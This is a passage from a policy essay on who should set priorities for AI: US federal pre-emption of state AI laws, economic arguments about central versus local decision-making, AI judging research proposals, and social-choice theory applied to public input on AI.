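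The cost of complying with a patchwork of rules depends on whether the rules conflict. A developer can meet both the New York and the California deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Compliance would be much more expensive if two states required different audit methods, or defined a serious incident so differently that the developer needed two monitoring systems.

The main argument for leaving states free is that they can test policies. Oates notes that several American policies succeeded locally or in individual states before the federal government adopted them. The same may be happening with AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the federal draft borrowed many safety provisions from the state laws but changed the penalties and the definition of a critical safety incident. If Congress had barred state laws in 2025, it would have had fewer examples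 to draw on.

States might also compete for AI companies by weakening their rules, which would be an argument for a national minimum. Oates found little sign of this when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s. Studies of the period found no fall in spending on pollution control and no decline in environmental quality. This is only mildly reassuring, because an AI company can probably move its offices more easily than a chemical firm can move a factory.

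### Attempts to override state laws

Federal pre-emption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces a year of attempts at pre-emption, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act. The table also includes the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

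| Date | Attempt | Intended effect on state laws | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order | A federal task force sues states; states with "onerous" AI laws lose some broadband money | In force, but overrides no law by itself |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Congress sets a "minimally burdensome" national standard | A recommendation |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | No state laws on AI model development for three years | A discussion draft |
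| July 2026 | FTC policy statement | State laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation | A proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state obligations on developers in three areas | Not law; a rewrite is under way |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed the attempts by the White House and the FTC to override state law, arguing that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to do so. EPIC seems to be right about the executive order, which tells federal officials to challenge state laws but cannot repeal them. A lawsuit can still put pressure on a state. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. Suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending, and no court had ruled on the original act. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important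 safety and testing requirements.

Colorado's original act dealt largely with AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, whose effects fall mostly on people in the state. Under Oates's test, there is much less reason to override such a law than one on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to meeting the test than the executive order does. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would set national rules for the largest developers, including risk-management frameworks and independent audits. It would stop states from adding obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but states could still regulate organisations that use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy.

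Which state laws a federal bill would override depends on its exact wording. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, worries that courts could also apply the FRONTIER Act to laws that protect patients and consumers. It also objects that the override would take effect immediately and has no end date, while the federal audit system would take years to set up. For example, if Congress passed the bill in 2027 and federal audits began in 2030, Illinois could not require its own audits in 2028 and 2029. Congress could avoid that gap by leaving state audits in place until federal ones begin.

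The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, takes a position between the two camps. It thinks that Congress should reject the Great American AI Act as drafted, but that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. This fits the economics reasonably well, since a national rule justifies overriding state laws only where it does what those laws do.

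Congress had not passed any of these bills by the end of 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork to continue but think a federal standard is possible. The president could still veto such a standard. Even without a new statute, the executive branch can influence when companies release models.

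In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Of the options under discussion, this is closest to the national minimum that the spillovers from catastrophic misuse seem to require. It would not satisfy companies whose main complaint is the cost of the strictest state's rules, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective. If federal law required yearly audits and incident reports within 15 days, while a state required reports within 72 hours but no audits, the state law would be stricter on reporting and weaker on audits. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision, and the state's 72-hour deadline might survive only under the second approach.

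## Whether a central body can know what to prioritise

In Besley and Coate's model, a well-meaning central government can set the ideal amount of tutoring in every region, but only because the model assumes the government knows what each region needs. In practice, teachers, doctors and caseworkers have most of that knowledge. A central body that wants to rank tutoring against diagnosis has to collect it from them or do without it. Economists have argued for about a century, at first in a debate about socialism, over whether a planner could ever know enough.

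### Local knowledge and prices

The best-known argument that a central body could not know what to prioritise comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek was replying to economists such as Oskar Lange, who thought a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. He conceded that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. But he thought most economic decisions also depend on "the particular circumstances of time and place", which only the people on the spot know. They know, for example, which machine is idle, whose skills are being wasted and where spare stock could cover a shortage.

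Some of this knowledge never reaches the centre because nobody has put it into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a ward will ignore a new diagnostic system without being able to say why. Other knowledge is lost when officials compile statistics, because they have to add together things that differ in important ways. Suppose two hospitals each report ten spare hours of surgeons' time a week. One has all ten on Friday, and the other has twenty gaps of half an hour, which are too short for an operation. The ministry sees twenty spare hours, but surgeons can operate in only ten of them.

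Hayek argued that people need local knowledge but also need to know how scarce their resources are elsewhere, which they can learn from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users worldwide economise on it without needing to know about the mine. The same could happen with chip time. If its price rose from $2 to $3 an hour, a hospital would drop its least useful training runs, whatever had caused the rise.

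However, prices reflect only what people are able and willing to pay for. A claimant who has waited 60 days for rent money cannot bid for chip time, and trade between the four agencies cannot settle how large their budgets should be. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger on how to pursue a public aim than on which aims to fund. A minister could decide that faster benefit decisions are worth $300 million, pay the agency for each correct decision it makes within 20 days, and let it choose the staff and software.

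### How scientists coordinate

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a similar argument about research in *The Republic of Science* (1962). Scientists choose their own problems and adjust their plans as they read one another's results. Polanyi compared them to people working on a giant jigsaw puzzle. If the helpers divide the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces in any share will fit together. At a shared table, each helper can see when a neighbour has made a new move possible. A director who decided every move would slow the group to the speed of one person.

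No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields. Polanyi thought these overlapping judgements create common standards, which allow funders to compare astronomy with medicine. He did not mind whether the money came from one source or many, as long as it went to the scientists and subjects that other scientists considered most promising. He objected to a central body that tried to steer research itself.

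Polanyi's main evidence is a British attempt to set research priorities centrally. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on state funding for universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi thought the exercise pointless but helped to compile the list for chemistry, which he found vague and trivial. A year later, the Society sent the universities a letter that singled out seven recommendations for new research schools. The letter seems to have had almost no effect. The chemistry committee had called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, who was professor of physical chemistry there.

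Polanyi thought the Royal Society had proved that a central authority cannot effectively improve on what scientists do spontaneously. One unsuccessful survey, described by someone who had opposed it, does not prove such a general claim. The universities might have paid more attention if the list had come with money for new posts.

Polanyi's better example dates from January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Nobody could have funded Einstein's early work for its practical benefits. But the bomb came from an enormous government-directed programme, which began once physicists knew enough to set it a goal. Polanyi deliberately left aside the work of industrial and government laboratories, so his argument applies mainly to discovery,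 whereas many priorities for AI concern application. Processing benefit claims faster, for example, requires reliable software and clean records but probably no new science.

Polanyi's own account explains why scientists also neglect useful work. He lists three criteria of scientific merit: plausibility, scientific value (which combines accuracy, theoretical importance and intrinsic interest) and originality. Usefulness to the public is not among them. A team that turned the paper records of 400 rural clinics into usable data would score poorly on originality, even if diagnostic software could not work for those clinics' patients without that data. Scientists could adjust to one another perfectly and still leave the records unconverted for decades. A central funder could pay for the conversion without directing anyone else's research.

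### Two reviewers and two kinds of mistake

Whoever chooses projects will sometimes fund bad ones and sometimes reject good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, showed that an organisation's structure affects how often it makes each mistake, even if the people in it are equally competent. They compared hierarchies, in which a project must pass one level to reach the next, with what they called polyarchies, in which several people can each approve a project alone.

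Suppose two reviewers independently judge 100 projects, 70 of which are good. Each reviewer passes 80 per cent of the good projects and 30 per cent of the bad ones. If both have to agree, 64 per cent of the good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 9 per cent of the bad ones (0.3 × 0.3) go ahead. If one approval is enough, a project is stopped only when both reviewers reject it, so 96 per cent of the good projects and 51 per cent of the bad ones go ahead. The table also includes a single reviewer and counts each good project as a gain of 1.

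| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Net gain if a bad project costs 1 | Net gain if a bad project costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can approve | 67.2 | 15.3 | 51.9 | −85.8 |
| One reviewer decides alone | 56.0 | 9.0 | 47.0 | −34.0 |
| Both must approve | 44.8 | 2.7 | 42.1 | 17.8 |

Letting either reviewer approve works better when bad projects do little harm, because the extra good projects more than make up for the bad ones. If bad projects do a lot of harm, it is better to require both approvals. The three rules do equally well when a bad project loses about 1.8 times what a good one gains. On either side of that point, one of the two-reviewer rules beats a single reviewer, as long as the second review costs little. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the gains from more thorough evaluation against its cost.

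The harm from a mistake in setting AI priorities depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it. A school district that tries poor tutoring software can drop it after a term, so it makes sense for several funders to try different products. But once a developer has published a model that helps people design viruses, nobody can recall the copies. If a bad project causes a loss of 100, requiring two approvals still produces a net loss of about 225, while requiring four produces a gain of about 4. For errors on this scale, it may be better to approve nothing until the reviewers have better tests.

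Independent developers who can each release a model without permission already work under the permissive rule. Suppose ten of them build similar dangerous models, and each has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly judging its own model safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one will release its model is 97 per cent.

This is an argument for requiring several approvals, which is different from having one authority. Two separate bodies, such as a regulator and a hospital's ethics board, could each hold a veto. A single authority might leave the decision to one reviewer, as in the middle row of the table. It could also ask two of its own staff, but the second may hesitate to contradict a superior. The calculation is valid only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both relied on the same AI model and always made the same errors, the second approval would add nothing.

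Centralisation also makes an organisation depend more on who runs it. In a companion paper, *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralised system. A very capable leader appoints good people throughout the organisation, but a poor one can do damage just as widely. If half of all potential leaders are good, a country with one funding body has an even chance of a badly run programme. With ten bodies that choose their leaders independently, the chance that all ten are badly run is about one in a thousand, as is the chance that all ten are well run.

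### Whether AI can bring local knowledge to the centre

Hayek's argument depends on limits to how much information people can pass on and how much a central body can absorb. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that transformative AI would loosen both limits. They define transformative AI as AI that can do all human cognitive work, whereas Korinek and Lockwood's definition also includes physical work. Such systems could learn unwritten skills from recordings and other records of people at work, and a central office could copy what they had learned at almost no cost. They could also analyse far more of this information than any group of managers could read.

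Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, each of whom works with an asset such as a café. Managers can put effort into learning what their customers want, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. A manager who owns the café benefits from that effort even if the relationship with headquarters breaks down, and so has more reason to make it. In this model, Hayek's conclusion becomes one about property rights. Local ownership produces more in total as long as the manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, because headquarters could not run the café without that knowledge anyway.

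If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the gains from coordination start to count. With N identical managers, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on extra effort, and α is the share of that return a manager could get without headquarters. K is the number of local assets headquarters can track.

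For example, suppose there are 100 clinics and α is 0.5. If the health ministry can follow only ten of them, coordination has to multiply the return on effort by more than 15 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets the ministry follow all 100, a factor of just over 1.5 is enough. Central ownership might still be better below these thresholds, because the formula gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

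Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs in retail that information technology can move decisions from shops to headquarters. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987 and later decided centrally what each one would stock. But both companies could see within a day or so whether they had sold more. A ministry that prioritises AI for tutoring over AI for medical diagnosis may wait years for evidence, and even then it has no common measure, like sales, for comparing the two.

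AI could still help a central authority with questions of fact. For example, an AI system with access to the hospitals' computing logs and file records could probably find out in an afternoon why the health service had used so few of its chip hours by mid-year. That would leave the hospitals much less room to exaggerate their needs. But the hospitals could also use AI to write more persuasive bids or produce records that look like progress.

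Central control might also reduce local knowledge. A head teacher who chooses the tutoring software has a reason to find out which pupils it helps. If the ministry chooses, the head teacher may stop checking, and the ministry's system will then have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation can weaken people's incentive to invest in their skills.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI may do badly on rare cases, for which there is little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, when people have to react quickly. They expect the share of such exceptions to shrink as AI improves. But both limits matter for the years before transformative AI, which are likely to be turbulent.

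In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their work, Goldfarb argues that knowledge could just as well flow outwards from the centre. Managers at a restaurant chain's headquarters know a lot about marketing and supply chains, while local staff often follow a manual. With good enough AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock without a chain's help. Similarly, a small clinic might be able to plan purchases or analyse its patient data as well as a ministry does now. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, though he warns that this would also spread tools for cyberattacks.

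Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility but think that central control would still be better where local decisions depend heavily on one another. The disagreement then depends less on how capable AI becomes than on the size of λ, which varies between purposes. One school's choice of tutoring software has little effect on another's, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one hospital's computers can use it against every hospital with the same system. Better AI therefore strengthens the case for central defence against misuse much more than for central control of tutoring.

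### How well models and experts judge research

If a central body used AI to choose between projects, it would need models that can tell a good proposal from a bad one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. They had a Claude model write proposals in answer to research questions, and four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each question. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

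Before the discussions, the experts preferred the same proposal an estimated 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Afterwards, the estimate rose to 68 per cent for judgements in which they had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's scores with those of the two researchers who had been in the other discussion, so partners persuading each other does not fully explain the rise. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a method would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

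The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, on which the researchers' estimated agreement is 77 per cent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60 per cent of the time. Most of the others did about as well as chance, including two of the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

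The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had no discussion stage. Fable 5 also reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which is closer to what a funder has to do. The test measures agreement with experts, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Even so, these results give little support for letting a model allocate money to work whose results are hard to check. The result for experts matters at least as much, because it suggests that a funding panel whose members score proposals separately and never meet may produce a ranking that another panel would not repeat. This is a good reason for UKRI to use partial randomisation among its middle-ranked applications.

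*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models can come up with research plans as well as judge them. Six models read the literature in four fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers people published in those fields in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI gave the lowest marks to those that appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the proposals did not differ because they were better.

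Hayek and Polanyi might have accepted a division of labour in which a central office used AI to survey a field and list promising directions, and researchers worked out what to do about them. Two large national programmes already separate broad aims from detailed plans in roughly this way, though neither relies on AI to choose the aims.

### China's AI Plus initiative

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the programme's main targets, which are for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The central planning agency coordinates the work, and local governments are supposed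 to carry it out in ways that suit local conditions.

This arrangement answers part of Hayek's objection. Officials in Beijing do not have to know which factory needs which software, because a city government or the factory itself can decide. But the target is based on the assumption that wider use is desirable almost everywhere, and local officials may know of places where it isn't. A county hospital with an unreliable internet connection might gain more from a second ultrasound machine than from an AI agent. If its managers have to help meet an adoption target, they may install the agent anyway.

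The target is also the kind of statistic that Hayek distrusted. The State Council's document does not define how to count adoption, and a single figure would give the same weight to an unused chatbot as to a system that detects cancers early. A high figure also does not show that AI has had much effect. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, the share of firms using AI was already close to China's target for 2027, but most executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity.

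Ministries have turned the national aims into more detailed plans. In January 2026, eight government departments published one for manufacturing, with targets of 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 500 typical uses and 100 high-quality data sets by 2027. These are easier to count than "adoption", but they still measure activity. A target for fewer defective parts or less energy per tonne of steel would better measure whether the agents were useful.

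The first national deadline was still a year away in late 2026, so nobody could yet say whether China would meet it. The initiative's contribution will be harder to establish. China's official internet statistics recorded 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, two months before the State Council set its targets, and ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users without any government setting a target. Researchers could separate the policy's effect from growth that would have happened anyway by comparing cities that started early with similar ones that started late. They would need to measure waiting times, output or health, because comparing adoption rates would only show that officials had responded to the target.

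### What the Genesis Mission can show

The Genesis Mission has narrower aims. The Department of Energy drew up a list of 26 challenges, which the White House science adviser was then to review with other agencies. The department runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it has much of the expert knowledge that Hayek accepted a central body could have, but it is less likely to know which small university team has just had a good idea.

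The department can make up for this by letting teams propose their own methods, as it did when it offered them funding in March 2026. The challenges on its list range from nuclear energy to building construction, so the list excludes little. The people who review the teams' applications therefore make much of the choice, and their judgement may matter more than the wording of the list. The Royal Society's 1945 list was also broad, but the department can offer money and computing power, so researchers have a much stronger reason to pay attention to its list.

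The list and the funding are inputs, so they provide little evidence of whether the department chose well. The deadline for trying to demonstrate the shared platform was August 2026. A successful demonstration on one challenge would show that the data, models and machines work together, but not that the other 25 challenges deserved their places or that scientists would have made less progress by choosing their own problems. Nobody can judge until the mid-2030s whether the goal of doubling scientific productivity has been met.

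The department could learn more, and sooner, by reserving a tenth of its chip time for good projects outside the 26 challenges. After three years, independent scientists could compare the results of the listed and unlisted projects without knowing which were which. If the unlisted projects did as well, the list would have added little. UKRI could run a similar test with the applications it already selects partly by lot. The winners and losers of the lottery should be about equally good on average, so later differences would show how much the chip time had helped.

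## Whose values the priorities should reflect

A test based on UKRI's lottery could not show whether the country should have spent the chip time on fusion research or on benefit claims, because the answer depends on what people value.

### Disagreement about facts and about aims

Two ministers may disagree about AI tutoring because one thinks it greatly improves children's reading and the other thinks it barely helps. A good trial would settle that. But if they accept the trial's result and still disagree because one cares more about children learning to read and the other about elderly people living a few months longer, more data won't resolve the disagreement. Both still have a reason to argue about the data, since it is easier to say in public that a trial was too small than that some people's needs matter less.

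Surveys often ask about both predictions and priorities. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, includes a survey of 734 people. About 56 per cent expected AI to improve health care and diagnosis significantly. Someone who shares that prediction could still want the government to spend its money on something else.

### A voting cycle

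Voting can fail to settle a disagreement about aims even when everyone votes honestly. For example, three regions might have to choose one aim for a shared AI fund.

| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Health | Climate | Jobs |
| Coast | Climate | Jobs | Health |
| South | Jobs | Health | Climate |

North and South prefer health to climate, North and Coast prefer climate to jobs, and Coast and South prefer jobs to health. Whichever aim the regions choose by majority vote, two of the three would rather have the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

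In practice, the regions would probably vote on two aims first and then put the winner against the third. If they start with health against climate, health wins and then loses to jobs. If they start with climate against jobs, climate wins and then loses to health. If they start with jobs against health, jobs wins and then loses to climate. The aim left out of the first vote always wins, so the official who sets the order of votes can choose the result.

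Cycles may not be common. If each region were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. Cycles cannot arise when an odd number of voters vote on a single amount and each likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite. If the three regions' favourite amounts for safety testing are $100 million, $200 million and $300 million, $200 million beats both alternatives.

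Dividing a budget among several purposes is much less stable. Suppose each region cares only about its first choice, and the fund gives $300 million to each aim. North and Coast can outvote South and take $450 million each for health and climate. South can then offer North $500 million for health and keep $400 million for jobs, which leaves both better off. Coast can then make North or South a better offer. The bidding ends only when somebody has the power to stop it.

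### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people hold.
- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
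- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting breaks the second, as the three regions found. Giving points for each place in a ranking breaks the fifth, because moving jobs up or down a voter's list can change whether health ranks above climate. A minister who imposes a personal ranking avoids cycles but breaks the fourth.

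The theorem means that a central authority cannot always claim to have simply found the public's ranking, because the result may depend on the procedure it used. Every procedure must fail for some set of rankings, but one that fails rarely may be perfectly good. It therefore seems too strong to conclude, as some scholars following the political scientist William Riker do, that government by the will of the people is an illusion. The theorem also doesn't justify replacing the authority with a council of separate agencies, because the council would have to combine its members' rankings too.

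Arrow's conditions also limit people to submitting rankings. A procedure can avoid the impossibility by letting people report how much they care about each option. Suppose North scores health 10, climate 2 and jobs 0, Coast scores climate 10, jobs 9 and health 0, and South scores jobs 10, health 3 and climate 0. Jobs wins with 19 points, against 13 for health and 12 for climate. But adding the scores assumes that 10 points mean the same in every region, which Arrow doubted anyone could establish. Regions can also gain by exaggerating. If North raises its score for climate from 2 to 10, climate beats jobs by 20 points to 19, which North prefers.

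Discussion before the vote may also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the orderly pattern in the safety-testing example. For this to work, people need to agree on what the choice is mainly about, but not on the answer.

### When separate decisions avoid the problem

Distributed decisions seem to avoid these problems. In a talk at the Foresight Institute, the lawyer Puja Ohlhaver presented decentralised governance as an alternative to central control of advanced AI, which risks concentrating power. If each region had its own fund, North could spend on health, Coast on climate and South on jobs, so all three would get their first choice without a vote.

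As in Oates's theorem, this works if there are no spillovers or economies of scale. The regions still need to decide together if they share a supercomputer that is too expensive to build three times, or a risk such as catastrophic misuse.

The same difficulty is less visible in shared AI models. Developers often train a model on many people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the training formula to a hidden ballot box, because it combines conflicting judgements into one pattern of behaviour by a voting rule that nobody openly chose. Regions could avoid some of this by adapting the model separately, for example to give different answers about religion in schools, but they would still need a common rule on whether the model may help design a virus.

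When each region decides for its own territory, the result can be one that every region likes less than an available alternative. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that giving each person a protected area of choice can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. For example, suppose only one province can run a trial of an AI companion for lonely teenagers. A cautious province would prefer no trial, but would rather run it under close supervision than leave it to an enthusiastic neighbour. The neighbour would most like the cautious province to run it, because that might change minds there, but would rather run it alone than have no trial. If they decide separately, the cautious province declines and the neighbour goes ahead, although both would have preferred the cautious province to run it. They could agree on that in advance, but each would give up some of its freedom to decide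 alone.

### Who counts, and how

Any institution that wants to follow the public's values must first make three choices. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls them standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they value) and aggregation (how to combine the answers). Baum writes about the values that designers build into AI, but he notes that the same choices arise whenever a group makes a decision.

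Whether someone's values should count is hardest to settle for people who cannot speak for themselves. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and these children will live with today's decisions longest. Future generations have even more at stake and cannot answer a survey. A representative could speak for them, but other people would have to choose that representative.

The way people's values are measured can change the result, even when the same people are asked. In the Swiss survey, 59 per cent were very or extremely concerned about job losses. But when respondents could choose up to two priorities for national AI policy, preventing unemployment and supporting workers got only 9.1 per cent of the choices, against 36.4 per cent for protecting personal data. Baum gives a more extreme example from 41 studies of how people value the future, which found yearly discount rates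 from minus 6 per cent to infinity. At minus 6 per cent, a benefit of 100 in thirty years is worth about 640 today. At plus 6 per cent it is worth 17, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. An authority could therefore justify putting climate first or last by its choice of study.

The method of aggregation matters just as much. If South has eight million people and the other two regions have one million each, voting by region produces a cycle, but jobs wins easily when the vote is by person. Small and large states face a similar choice in international bodies.

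Baum argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the process itself, because someone has to set it up before it can decide anything. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

### Public input into AI models

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment that let members of the public write the principles for training a language model. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements, such as that the AI should be respectful. The organisers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant, offensive or unclear. Participants cast 38,252 votes on the statements.

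Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and in effect kept statements that scored at least 0.723. If one group were twice the size of the other, a statement backed by everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one would have 83 per cent support overall, but it would score only 0.5 and be dropped.

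About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the principles already used by Anthropic, which took part in the experiment. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories tested, and did equally well in language and maths. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

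*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this, since a large group cannot simply outvote a smaller one. But it protects only the groups the software finds. If blind users made up 3 per cent of each group, a statement they all opposed could still score 0.94.

A more serious limitation of the experiment as a guide to setting priorities is that participants voted on each principle separately, so they could support both free speech and protection from harm without choosing between them. Low polarisation is much easier to achieve without such trade-offs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles to the model.

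### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helped run the experiment, later organised Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) lists seven rounds with 7,522 people in total. Each round had between 971 and 1,280 people from roughly 55 to 65 countries. The organisation's own totals vary. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts more than 6,000 people in seven rounds, while its *Democracy and AI* counts over 10,000 in six.

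Participants write opinions and vote on each other's. Nobody can vote on everything, so the platform, Remesh, estimates the missing votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) puts its reported accuracy at 75 to 80 per cent. At that rate, if someone votes on 20 of 100 opinions, 16 to 20 of the 80 estimated votes would be wrong. Random mistakes would largely cancel out across a thousand people, but mistakes concentrated among people with unusual views would make those views look rarer than they are.

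The sample matches the world's population well by gender and fairly well by continent. It scores only 0.34 out of 1 on country, gender and age together, partly because a thousand people cannot fill every combination of the three. Online recruitment is a more worrying source of bias. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses World Values Survey data from 40,960 people, of whom 47 per cent viewed AI favourably, 35 per cent viewed it unfavourably and nearly 12 per cent had never heard of it. An online panel probably includes few people from that last group, though AI may soon affect their benefits or medical care.

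Across countries, participants wanted transparency, explanations and a way to challenge automated decisions. Their answers about authority are harder to interpret. About 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. A government that saw only the first figure might think it had a mandate to hand decisions to AI, but the second suggests otherwise.

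The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to check their assumptions and decide what to test. It does not report that any of them had to follow the results. It hopes that by 2027 governments and companies will build such input into decisions about releasing and buying AI models.

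### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

In a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen partly by lot hears from experts and deliberates before making proposals. The EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva, held one on AI over four days in November 2025. It invited 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland to complete a survey. Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery.

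Among the volunteers, 49 per cent had a degree, compared with 44 per cent of the survey's respondents. The lottery more than corrected for this, as 37.5 per cent of the final group had a degree. It could not correct for differences the organisers did not measure, such as how strongly people felt about AI.

The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. Members also asked that everyone stay free to choose whether to use AI. They faced more pressure to choose than the American participants did, cutting eight groups of issues to five, but they did not have to fit their proposals into a budget.

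One proposal was for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. An EPFL professor had given the opening presentation. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and might well have wanted research funding anyway. Still, an organiser with no stake in the answer would have been more convincing. The report describes the proposals as a working basis for further debate, so no government has to act on them.

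Ireland may go further. A jury of 24 people there made 25 recommendations on AI in health care (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025), and in June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly that could set binding goals and safety limits, while towns and cities would decide local questions such as whether to allow a data centre. Binding powers would make such an assembly matter more, but would also raise the question of why 40 people, or 400, should decide for everyone else.

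### Authorisation and the freedom to opt out

A legitimate institution has the right to decide for others, not just the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes two influential accounts of where that right comes from. John Locke based it on consent, which people could give tacitly by living in a country. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought tacit consent was not enough and that citizens had to take an active part in justifying the laws. For AI priorities, Rousseau's view favours institutions that the people affected have authorised, for example by voting. Locke's view gives more weight to the freedom to opt out, because tacit consent means little unless people can refuse.

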